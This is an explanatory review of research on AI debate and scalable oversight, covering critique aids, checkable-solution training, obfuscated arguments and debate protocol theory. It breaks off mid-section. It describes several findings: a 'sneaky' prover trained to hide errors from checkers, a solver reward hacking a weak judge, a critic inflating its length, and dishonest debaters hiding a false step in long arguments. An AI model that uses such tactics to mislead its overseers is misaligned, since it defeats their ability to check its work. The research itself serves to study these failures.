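False alarms matter more as an argument gets longer. Suppose a critic wrongly flags 1 percent of the sound steps in a 1,000-step argument that has one false step. If it also flags the false step, the judge has about 11 steps to check instead of 1,000, but still has to recognize which one is false. If it misses the false step, the error is among the roughly 990 steps it didn't flag.

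A critique can also be wrong, so researchers have asked people to assess critiques too. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this with exam questions. On one set of mathematics problems, a small AI model answered 46 percent correctly. People who criticized its answers were right 53 percent of the time, and people who criticized AI critiques of answers were right 56 percent of the time. These gains are small. On an English exam, people took an average of 22 minutes to answer questions themselves but only 15 to assess critiques of answers, even though they had more to read.

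Other kinds of help have done less. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people to discuss difficult questions with an AI model that answered 75 percent of them correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. When a model is usually right, as this one was, an aid that makes people more skeptical can lead them to reject correct answers as often as it helps them catch wrong ones.

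In a second experiment, participants checked long AI answers by researching them online, and half the participants also received the model's advice on how to check. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. They may have looked mainly for evidence that agreed with what they had just read. More time and more sources may therefore not be enough to keep judges from accepting a wrong answer they have already read.

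Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people working with an AI model did better than people or the model alone. They found that people had probably helped by knowing things the model didn't. This advantage will shrink as models improve. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, though they may have sent more messages about the harder questions.

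### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can train a model to write answers that are easier to check, instead of adding a critique. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems, training a small model to check solutions and a much stronger one to write them. They rewarded the stronger model for getting the checker to accept correct solutions in a "helpful" role and incorrect solutions in a "sneaky" role.

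As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones, even though the training had used only a machine checker. Because the same process produced both clearer solutions and better-hidden errors, a developer would have to make sure that a model stayed in its helpful role. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that such training aims at readable reasoning rather than true conclusions. The school problems were also short, so the result doesn't show that people could follow a solution with hundreds of steps.

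### Reading long reasoning

The written reasoning of current AI models can be well over a hundred sentences long. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to find the errors in an example. Several complained that it was too long and had no summary. Four could not trace its conclusions back to their premises, partly because the model kept revising what it had written earlier.

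The researchers then built ReasonDiag, a tool that splits the reasoning into sentences, identifies which ones depend on which, and marks likely errors. It searches the web to check facts and uses a logic program to check whether a step follows from its premises. If it marks a step as false, it also highlights the later steps that rely on it.

One user, a mathematics student, examined a 97-step solution to an arithmetic problem. The tool showed that the final answer depended on an error, so she started there and followed the highlighted path back to the mistake. The model had borrowed from the thousands digit in a subtraction without reducing that digit by one. She could ignore most of the other steps because the tool showed her which ones the answer relied on.

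The error detector is unreliable. Chen and colleagues tested it on 13 pieces of reasoning that averaged 156 sentences. It found 80 percent of the errors on average, but only 31 percent of the sentences it flagged were wrong. A simpler method, which asked the AI model GPT-5 about each sentence, found 66 percent of the errors, and 43 percent of its flags were right. The researchers preferred more false alarms to more missed errors, because a user who suspects a missed error has to search the whole text.

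Sixteen users rated ReasonDiag 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the study did not measure whether they found more errors than people reading plain text. Their ratings are weak evidence that they did, because in the experiment by Lim and colleagues, people did not find errors best in the formats they preferred. Some ReasonDiag users found its diagrams unreadable when one step had many connections. The tool also can't show reasoning that a model never writes down.

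### Reducing a disagreement to one point

When two AI advisers disagree, a judge may not need to read either argument in full. Suppose they disagree about whether a company can repay a loan. They compare calculations and find that they differ only on next year's rent. The judge can then check the lease and ignore everything the advisers agree on.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a procedure around this idea. Two AI models start with different answers, one of them correct. In each of up to five rounds, they look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and either may switch to the other's answer. A weaker AI judge then gives the final answer. In the debates used for comparison, neither model could switch. The questions came from difficult exams in science and other subjects.

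| Method | AI judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No advice | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both advisers | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

The new method did best, but the two advisers usually decided the answer, in effect, rather than giving the judge a small point to check. They reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases on every set of questions, and the judge accepted the answer they agreed on in 605 of 607 cases. Accepting the answer of the better adviser in each pair would have been right 64.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than the whole procedure.

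Jiang and colleagues assume both advisers are trying to find the truth. If both wanted to mislead the judge or made the same mistake, they could agree on a wrong answer, and the judge would almost certainly accept it. Debate is meant to prevent that by giving one side a reason to keep objecting. Jiang and colleagues' method may still be useful for finding the disputed point in a long argument, but their study had no human judges and only 12 cases in which the advisers still disagreed at the end.

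### Can an AI judge take the person's place?

An AI judge can read thousands of arguments without getting tired, but it can make mistakes that a person wouldn't notice, and a panel of AI judges may share the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that debates helped people correct their judgments but didn't help weaker AI models correct theirs. Debate may therefore not work for AI judges even if it works for the people they replace.

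*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In each pair, a stronger model proposed an answer and the weaker one judged it. In debates, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of the five pairs, mostly by reducing false acceptances, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. False rejections stayed about the same.

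In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For instance, a critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge can work through that case. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. Letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable benefit beyond that of a single critique.

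These models had not been trained to persuade the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did train debaters, using questions about stories hidden from the judge, an AI model that also supplied the reward. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a single adviser to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement, which suggests that persuasion training helps the judge because the debaters face an opponent.

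### Debate as a training signal

A judge that works well at first may fail as the model it supervises learns to exploit its mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether a critic can prevent this. The researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge to decide whether each final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and the critic gained whatever reward the solver lost. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

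Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is a clear case of reward hacking. With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver stayed near its best accuracy. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent when the researchers used the correct answers as the reward. The stability matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

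An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this. Replies may therefore help more during training than in the experiments with untrained debaters, where they made no difference.

The method worked only when the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early tests without a limit, the critic's messages grew until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end this way unless developers restrict the debaters. They had success with limits of up to 150 words, but acknowledge that these can prevent a critic from explaining itself clearly. A critic that needed several pages to show why a step in a long argument was false could not do so within 150 words.

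The judge was also not much weaker than the model it supervised. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, whereas a person supervising a much more capable system might be unable to solve any. The judge assessed only the final answer, so the solver could earn a full reward for a right answer with faulty reasoning.

According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result when they also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with false criticisms. Kenton and colleagues say the problems were easier and the model could already solve most of them before training, which they think led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting its reasoning. Debate training may work better on harder problems, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to tell.

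### Can AI checkers find the first error?

To find where an argument went wrong, a judge needs to identify the first false step, because later steps may be wrong only because they depend on it. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 20 AI checkers on 1,000 records of AI agents at work. Human experts had labeled each action as helpful, neutral or wrong, and they counted an action as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake.

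The best checker, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, labeled 81.6 percent of the actions correctly. But it found the first error, or recognized that there was none, in only 65.8 percent of the records. The table shows its results for each of the four kinds of task.

| Task | Average actions per record | Actions labeled correctly | First error identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts | about 4 | 75.8% | 70.4% |
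| Web research | about 7 | 79.7% | 65.2% |
| Using software tools | about 10 | 81.8% | 64.0% |
| Customer service conversations | about 14 | 83.4% | 63.6% |

As the records got longer, this checker labeled more actions correctly but got slightly worse at finding the first error. A checker can therefore score well on individual steps and still have a weakness that matters more in a long argument. But the tasks also differed in kind and difficulty, and the last three scores for finding the first error are too close to show a trend. Some other checkers did worst on web research and better on the longer customer service records.

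Smaller models had much more trouble. One model's accuracy at finding the first error fell from 59 percent on the first kind of task to 29 percent on the second. Newer models would probably score higher, but the records were short compared with the arguments that scalable oversight may require. Even the longest kind averaged only about 14 actions, and the best checker was wrong about the first error in more than a third of those records.

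## Why can a false step stay hidden in a long argument?

Debate can save a judge from checking a whole argument only if the honest debater knows which step is false. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, so at least one step must be false, but neither knows which one. Researchers found this problem in experiments with human debaters, and they still disagree about how often it would arise between AI systems.

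### The physics debates

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in every role. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how people who knew physics well argued over questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but confusing problems that need little mathematics. One question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The correct answer is that it stays the same. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges who knew little physics to be right more than 90 percent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

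Free-form debates were unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions or steered the exchange away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers therefore made debaters split their arguments into a few short claims. Each new round dealt with just one disputed claim from the round before, until the judge had only a very narrow point to decide.

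Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" displaces more water, so the water spills over. The remaining ice does displace more than it did before, but the ice and air together do not. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which claim was under attack. To prevent this, the team let the honest debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, whose answers could not be tailored to later arguments. Because a person can't be copied, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could answer instead.

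These rules seemed to help, but Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Each claim in the argument rested on smaller claims, forming a tree. The honest debater could not tell which early branch contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it except by examining every claim. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, arguments like this were possible for all the physics questions they had been studying.

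The evidence for this is limited. In an interview with AI safety podcast host Filan (2021), Barnes said that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a practiced debater could produce more. They also had not systematically asked other experts to look for the errors, according to a reply in the comments on the 2020 report. The report gives no figure for how often such arguments misled judges.

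### Does RSA-2048 have prime factors?

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, which are extremely hard to find. The debaters disagree about whether the number has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater says that it does, because a mathematical test shows that the number isn't prime. Such a test doesn't have to find a factor. For instance, if p is an odd prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p always leaves a remainder of 1. But dividing 2¹⁴, or 16,384, by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime. The honest debater also has to prove that the test is reliable, so they give a lemma and argue that the test must be right if the lemma is true.

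The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows from the test that at least one of these claims is false. In the 2018 example about counting primes, the honest debater could count the primes in each half of the range and say which total was wrong. Here, the honest debater would need to know where the factors are to say which claim is false.

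The honest debater can answer the first split, because one factor of RSA-2048 must be smaller than its square root and the other must be larger. But the dishonest debater can then split the numbers below the square root into a lower and an upper part, and claim that neither contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, and the honest debater doesn't know which. Anyone who could always identify the false claim could keep halving the range and find the factor after about a thousand splits, so reliably finding the false half is as hard as factoring the number.

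Checking claims at random doesn't help much. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, describes a version in which the dishonest debater divides the range into many intervals and claims that none contains a factor. At most two of these claims are false. With a million intervals of equal size, a judge who checked 1,000 at random would have about a 0.2 percent chance of finding a false one.

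The dishonest debater can make the same complaint as the honest one, by insisting that the proof of the primality test has a mistake somewhere. So whichever argument the judge examines, one debater says it is almost certainly sound, and the other says it must contain an error but can't point to it. Checking a few steps is unlikely to help the judge tell the arguments apart, because the steps checked in the obfuscated argument will almost always be true, like those in the correct one.

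Barnes and Christiano don't believe this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If the opponent can't find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor of RSA-2048 is very weak evidence that none exists. A computer could also check a formal proof that the test works. Barnes and Christiano use the example because it is simple, and they thought their physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

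### Why correct arguments can look just as bad

Correct arguments often become long and conjunctive when written out for a layperson, so a judge who rejected every such argument because one false step can ruin it would also reject correct ones. An expert can answer the ice cube question in a sentence: a floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the ice weighs the same after it melts. A layperson may also want to know why floating objects do this and whether air trapped in the ice makes a difference.

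Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments and reached around 30 sub-claims in each before expanding half of the tree. In the iceberg argument, only one branch had reached a point that a judge could decide directly. They admitted that the honest debater would probably lose at one of the sub-claims and would have to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces acting on the iceberg.

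The judge's task was also hard at the ends of the branches, where the debaters' probabilities for a claim were never further apart than about 100 percent and 96 percent. Doubts this small are enough for a dishonest debater, because small chances of error add up over 30 or more sub-claims.

The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater about one of these ends, a requirement that Barnes and Christiano call probably unreasonable. The threshold is high because their scoring rule heavily penalizes overconfidence. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9 percent chance of being true and the dishonest debater gives it 96 percent. Under a logarithmic rule of the kind they used, the honest debater scores better only if the judge puts the probability above about 98.9 percent. A judge who thought the claim was 97 percent likely would favor the dishonest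 debater, even though the claim was true.

Experts often have good reasons for a belief that they can't turn into a short argument for a layperson, because they use concepts the layperson lacks and may trust those concepts from long experience. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90 percent confident in far more cases than they can support with an argument a layperson could verify step by step. An honest debater may therefore have to present an argument quite different from the reasoning that led to the answer, and the debaters may find that argument no easier to search for flaws than an obfuscated one.

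AI models may have the same difficulty with rules of thumb learned from data. In the interview with Filan, Barnes said a debater might try to justify such a rule by stating how well it worked on each half of the training data, and the opponent could challenge whichever figure was wrong. But an efficient model would not record how the rule performed on every example, so neither debater would know which figure to dispute.

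### From a short computation to a very long argument

In principle, a person could follow anything an AI system computes if somebody divided it into small enough steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* bases this on a widely held assumption in computer science, that any computer can imitate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. The number of steps then grows no faster than some fixed power of the original number, such as its square or cube. Theorists consider that increase modest, but it can still make an argument far too long to write down.

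Suppose an AI system reaches a conclusion in 1,000 steps that only an AI can judge. Each of these takes 1,000 simpler steps to justify, and each simpler step takes 1,000 more that a person can judge. The complete argument for a human judge then has a billion steps. Checking one step a minute, without sleep, would take a person about 1,900 years.

A debate that narrowed the dispute, as in the prime-counting example, could avoid nearly all of this work. At each level, the system would expand only the step its opponent disputed, so the debaters would write out 3,000 steps instead of a billion. But this works only if the opponent can identify the false step at each level. If the opponent knows only that one of the 1,000 steps is false, the debaters may have to expand all of them.

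The gap could be especially wide for knowledge a model gained in training. In an example from the same post, the human-readable justification might be as long as the entire training dataset, even though the model learned a shortcut that gives the answer almost immediately.

### Which arguments could a judge still trust?

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters can't be relied on to find flaws, a judge can trust only arguments whose flaws a random search would find. Such an argument could be short enough for the debaters to find a single false step, or robust enough that its conclusion would be wrong only if many steps were false. People could still verify some arguments too long to follow unaided, but those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used to train the model. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either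 kind of argument.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between robust and fragile arguments with an AI system that claims most published papers on a subject support some conclusion. If the system lists two-thirds of the papers as support, but in fact no majority supports the conclusion, then at least a quarter of the listed papers must be wrong or misdescribed. Checking ten of them at random would find at least one bad paper about 94 percent of the time. But if the system lists 50 out of 99 papers, one bad paper is enough to overturn the majority, and ten checks would find it only 20 percent of the time.

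Fragile arguments provably take a lot of work to check under any debate rules that use people's answers but no information about how people reach them. Designers can discourage debaters from making fragile arguments, but this also excludes some correct ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) acknowledges that its own method cannot tell true arguments from false ones when they are fragile, and that for some problems every practical argument may be fragile. Guarding against false arguments on those problems means rejecting true ones as well.

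### Would the problem be common?

Researchers have taken the problem seriously since 2020. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. It names obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to give the right answers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that finding a way around them is an area of active research. Neither paper estimates how often such arguments would occur.

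One reason for optimism is that people may be able to recognize such arguments by their form. To hide a false step, a debater has to spread the doubt thinly over many steps, so that none looks much weaker than the rest. This is easy when the argument is about the factors of a large number, but a commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggested that it may often be hard in other cases, and that debaters may be able to tell when it is hard. The commenter also thought that even a false translation from a poorly understood language might soon contradict itself.

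Recognizing the form takes expertise, though. Barnes told Filan that she might get suspicious if somebody used a complicated argument about forces where physicists would normally use a simpler one about energy, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A debate judge usually lacks the expertise too, and an honest debater who senses that something is wrong may not be able to explain why.

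The honest debater might instead convince the judge that any error in the honest argument would be easy to find. This works in the RSA example. A debater who understands the proof of the primality test can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right, so an opponent with the same knowledge should be able to name a false one. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about the method that can't be used to judge fragile arguments, Barnes hoped for rules that would distinguish arguments in which the debaters can find errors from those in which they can't. A judge could then trust even some long, fragile arguments. But a debater may believe that errors would be easy to find because of an intuition built on many past examples, and the judge has no way to check that intuition.

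Barnes, one of the people who reported the problem, also gave reasons in that discussion why it might be rare. Her 2020 method for building obfuscated arguments may not work for every false claim. Honest debaters may usually be able to find a compact, robust argument for what they know, and those in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics when they could, for example, have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also thought exceptions were easy to name, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation.

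Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how many questions have robust arguments. They point out that a judge would also need some reason to believe the lines of evidence are independent.

### Could later experiments have found it?

Irving wrote in the same discussion that experiments since the original report had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments. An experiment is underpowered if it is too small or insensitive to reveal an effect that exists. Suppose judges are usually right in about 80 percent of debates, but obfuscated arguments decide one debate in 20 and the judges get all of those wrong. Accuracy would fall by about four points. In a study of 100 debates, chance alone often produces a change that large.

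To test whether a long argument can hide a false step, an experiment also needs questions whose answers depend on such an argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that hiding information from judges leaves their reasoning abilities intact. So although Michael and colleagues found little obfuscation in debates about a story hidden from the judges, their result doesn't show what would happen when no single fact settles the dispute. The debate itself could be short, because the debaters may follow only one path through the longer argument.

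Barnes favored experiments that test whether well-trained judges, who know more about the subject and study each debate closely, reach the right answer with very high reliability. Many experiments test only whether debate does better than some alternative by a statistically significant margin. That takes a large number of cases, which encourages researchers to keep each one cheap and shallow. In the same discussion, the researcher Jacob Pfau proposed having debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof visible to them but not to the judge. A dishonest debater could offer a different, valid proof, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau wanted to learn how often robust arguments exist for this kind of expert judgment.

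In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train AI models with the method that Brown-Cohen and Irving describe, in which one model splits a claim into sub-claims and another estimates how likely each is to be true. They used questions about long passages, and their models had one to eight billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Neither model learned its role well. The first often produced sub-claims that had little to do with the original claim, and the second's estimates did not steadily improve.

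Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn in training, but models this small may have been too weak for the task. The experiment also didn't test whether the method catches hidden errors. Guan and Hou kept the arguments shallow to save computing power and had no set of arguments with known hidden flaws.

In 2025, Irving said that he and his colleagues hoped to build datasets to probe obfuscated arguments and to run more debates with human participants. No published experiment appears to have measured how often such arguments defeat a trained honest debater. To measure this, researchers would need to plant errors in long arguments, mix these with correct arguments of the same length and form, and give them all to debaters who did not know which were which.

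## Can a judge inspect a small part of an argument and still be right?

In the debate about counting primes, the judge tested one number out of a million and still reached the right verdict. Theorists have since tried to prove when such a small check is enough. A judge can safely skip almost all of a long argument if an opponent can find the false step, or if the conclusion would still hold despite a few false steps. But the proofs also assume that the judge is right about the part they do check.

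### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that, if both sides play perfectly, debate can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. A computer can answer these questions, given enough time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. One example is who would win Othello on a very large board if neither player made a mistake. The time the judge needs also grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With a single adviser and no opponent, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers have proofs short enough to read. Theorists call this class NP and generally believe it is much smaller than PSPACE.

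*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches why an opponent helps so much. One debater, Alice, defends an answer, and the other, Bob, tries to show that it is wrong. Suppose Alice claims that a computer program prints "yes" after 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Nobody could write out that many steps, so she describes what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point. If the program doesn't print "yes", either it never gets from the start to her halfway state, or it doesn't get from there to "yes". Bob says which half is wrong, and Alice describes the midpoint of that half. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks it.

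The program's memory has to be modest because Alice must write down its contents in every round. Running time hardly matters, because a program that takes twice as long needs only one more round.

However, Bob has to know which half is wrong. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run the program and find out. The 2018 proof avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one may be able to win with an obfuscated argument.

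### Reading 23 bits of a million-step computation

An opponent who can find errors also saves the judge a lot of reading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted how many bits, or single yes-or-no entries, the judge has to read. They represent a computation as a circuit made of gates, each of which is like one very small step in an argument. A gate takes two true-or-false inputs and produces one true-or-false output. An AND gate, for example, produces "true" only if both inputs are true.

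Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then either accepts her work or gives the number of a gate whose output he says doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge looks up that gate's output and its two inputs in Alice's list and checks only that gate. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong, because she would have reached the right answer if every gate were correct. If she made no mistakes, any gate Bob names will pass the check.

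The judge reads at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates in the circuit. If the circuit has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) gates, Bob needs 20 bits to name one of them, since 20 yes-or-no choices distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities. The gate's output adds one bit and its inputs add two, for a total of 23. For the same circuit, Alice has to write more than a million entries and Bob has to search them for an error. Each doubling of the circuit adds only one bit to the judge's reading, so a circuit with about a billion gates (2³⁰) would require 33 bits.

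The judge's work would be the same if the million gates formed a single chain, each depending on the one before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a method in which the judge's work grows with the length of the chain. The debaters trace the disputed answer back through the circuit, gate by gate, until they reach an input that the judge can look up. The judge reads one bit for each gate on the path and one for the input, which could be over a million bits for the million-gate chain.

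No set of rules could reduce the judge's reading much further. Each reading gives a yes or no, so 20 readings can lead a judge to only about a million different places. If any of a million input bits could change the answer, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which takes about 20 readings. Choosing some of the places at random lowers this minimum by at most three readings.

The same method can shorten a judge's own reasoning. If the judge would need a long calculation to decide who won, Alice can write out that calculation too, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that for every question in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

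Twenty of the 23 bits only specify where the judge should look, and the other three might show that Alice wrote "true" for "true AND false", which is an easy mistake to spot. Most arguments that people care about don't consist of such simple steps. A judge may need an hour to decide whether a paragraph supports a claim, even though the answer is also just one bit.

A debate about ordinary work can still narrow in a similar way. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function's steps, and the reviewer objects to one that relies on a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version of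 the library from the one in use. A person can then look up the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need as little reading as their theory predicts. They also don't know how much a judge would have to read if the debaters had limited computing power, or if some steps required judgments about human values.

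### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a protocol for debaters with limited computing power. They called it doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. Alice writes out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob checks the steps and challenges one if he thinks it is false. He can find any false step because he can assess each one by itself, so a dishonest Alice can't hide an error in a claim she never expands.

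This works only if the full argument is short enough to write down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares the requirement to making a programmer document how and why every piece of code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism. In the earlier example, where an AI system's 1,000 steps became a billion when explained to a layperson, Alice would have to write out all billion steps, even though the judge might look at only one.

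Human judgments also vary. If 70 percent of people would call a summary fair, Alice can't just write "fair" and continue. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* restates a version of the protocol that deals with this. Alice gives the probability of each possible answer, and a random number that neither debater controls determines which answer the argument continues with. If Bob thinks one of her probabilities is wrong, he stops the debate. The judge then estimates that probability by collecting many independent human judgments on that one step.

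The conclusion also must not be too sensitive to small changes in these probabilities. Theorists measure this sensitivity with a number, K. If K is 1, shifting the probabilities of the human answers by up to one percentage point changes the probability of the conclusion by at most about one point. Even then, the formula requires about 20 million human judgments on the disputed step. That total doesn't grow with the length of the argument, and such proofs often use much larger numbers than a practical system would need. But a protocol that theorists call efficient may still require far too many human judgments to be practical.

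### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* introduced a protocol in 2025 that keeps debates short without requiring Bob, the estimator, to find the false step. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and they debate that sub-claim next. The older rules made Bob choose which sub-claim to attack, so he had to guess when the argument was obfuscated. Now Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates, and Bob wins if neither of them can find a flaw.

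In the RSA-2048 debate, a dishonest Alice claims that neither of two ranges contains a prime factor, although exactly one does. If Bob has no idea which, he can give each claim a 50 percent chance of being true. To correct him, Alice would have to know where the factor is. She can't keep insisting that both claims are true if she can't say which of his estimates is too low.

Bob's estimates only have to be good enough that Alice can't tell them from the truth, and the paper proves that he can produce such estimates with not much more computing power than she has. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, so it has to treat her strategy as fixed, whereas both debaters would keep changing during training.

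The guarantee against false claims also holds only on average over a set of questions. If a developer used the protocol on 10,000 questions, an honest Bob could still lose on a small share of them, and nobody would know which ones. This may be good enough for training, where the aim is to reward honesty most of the time, but less so for a single decision with very high stakes.

Bob's freedom to express doubt makes it harder for Alice to defend some correct arguments. Suppose her argument has 1,000 sub-claims, all true and all necessary. If Bob gives each an independent 99.9 percent chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 37 percent chance of being correct by his estimates. To defend her conclusion, Alice would have to show that some of his estimates are too low, which is hard because each is off by only a tenth of a percentage point.

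An honest Alice is therefore sure to win only if she can find a stable argument, one where small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims can't greatly affect the conclusion. For example, a programmer might support a claim that some code works by supplying many tests. Bob could doubt each test, but together they could still make a strong case. Alice needs just one stable way to split her claim, and training should teach her to use it because she will tend to lose with the others. If no stable argument exists, she may lose even when she is right, but an honest Bob can still defeat false claims on average, so stability is needed only to keep true claims from being rejected.

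Stability is difficult to define correctly. A faulty definition in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and corrected it by revising how the definition measures small changes in probability.

### Picking a sub-claim at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed simpler rules for the same kind of question. Alice again splits her claim into sub-claims, but she also says whether each one is true or false. Both sides have agreed in advance how these answers determine the main claim, for instance by majority. Bob first calculates how easily a few wrong answers could change the result. If they could change it too easily, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with odds based on the argument's structure, and the debate moves to that sub-claim. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges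 the last sub-claim, and Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together, but the protocol avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments because he never has to know which of Alice's answers is false.

In the earlier example about published papers, Alice lists two-thirds of them as support for a conclusion that needs a majority. If there is no majority, at most half of the papers support the conclusion, so at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers are falsely listed. A random pick from her list therefore has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of being a false entry.

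If someone lists only 50 of 99 papers to show that a majority support a claim, every entry must be correct, and a judge who checks one at random has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding a single false entry.

Li and colleagues measure this difference with a number they call the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Bob picks an answer at random, with the odds set to maximize his guaranteed chance of picking a false one, whichever answers Alice has lied about. That chance is 1/ρ, so ρ is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. The table gives ρ for other majorities among 99 papers.

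| Papers listed as support | False entries if there is no majority | Chance that one pick finds a false entry | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | at least 1 | at least 2% | 50 |
| 51 | at least 2 | at least 4% | 25.5 |
| 55 | at least 6 | at least 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | at least 17 | at least 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | at least 50 | at least 51% | 2.0 |

Even a small margin makes an argument much easier to check. Moving from 50 papers to 55, for example, makes it more than five times easier. A conjunctive argument has no margin, so its sensitivity equals its number of steps.

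### The cost of several levels

If people can't judge a sub-claim directly, Alice has to split it again. For instance, to show that a paper supports her conclusion, she may need separate claims about its data and its methods. Let d be the number of levels in the argument, and suppose the sensitivity at each level is at most ρ.

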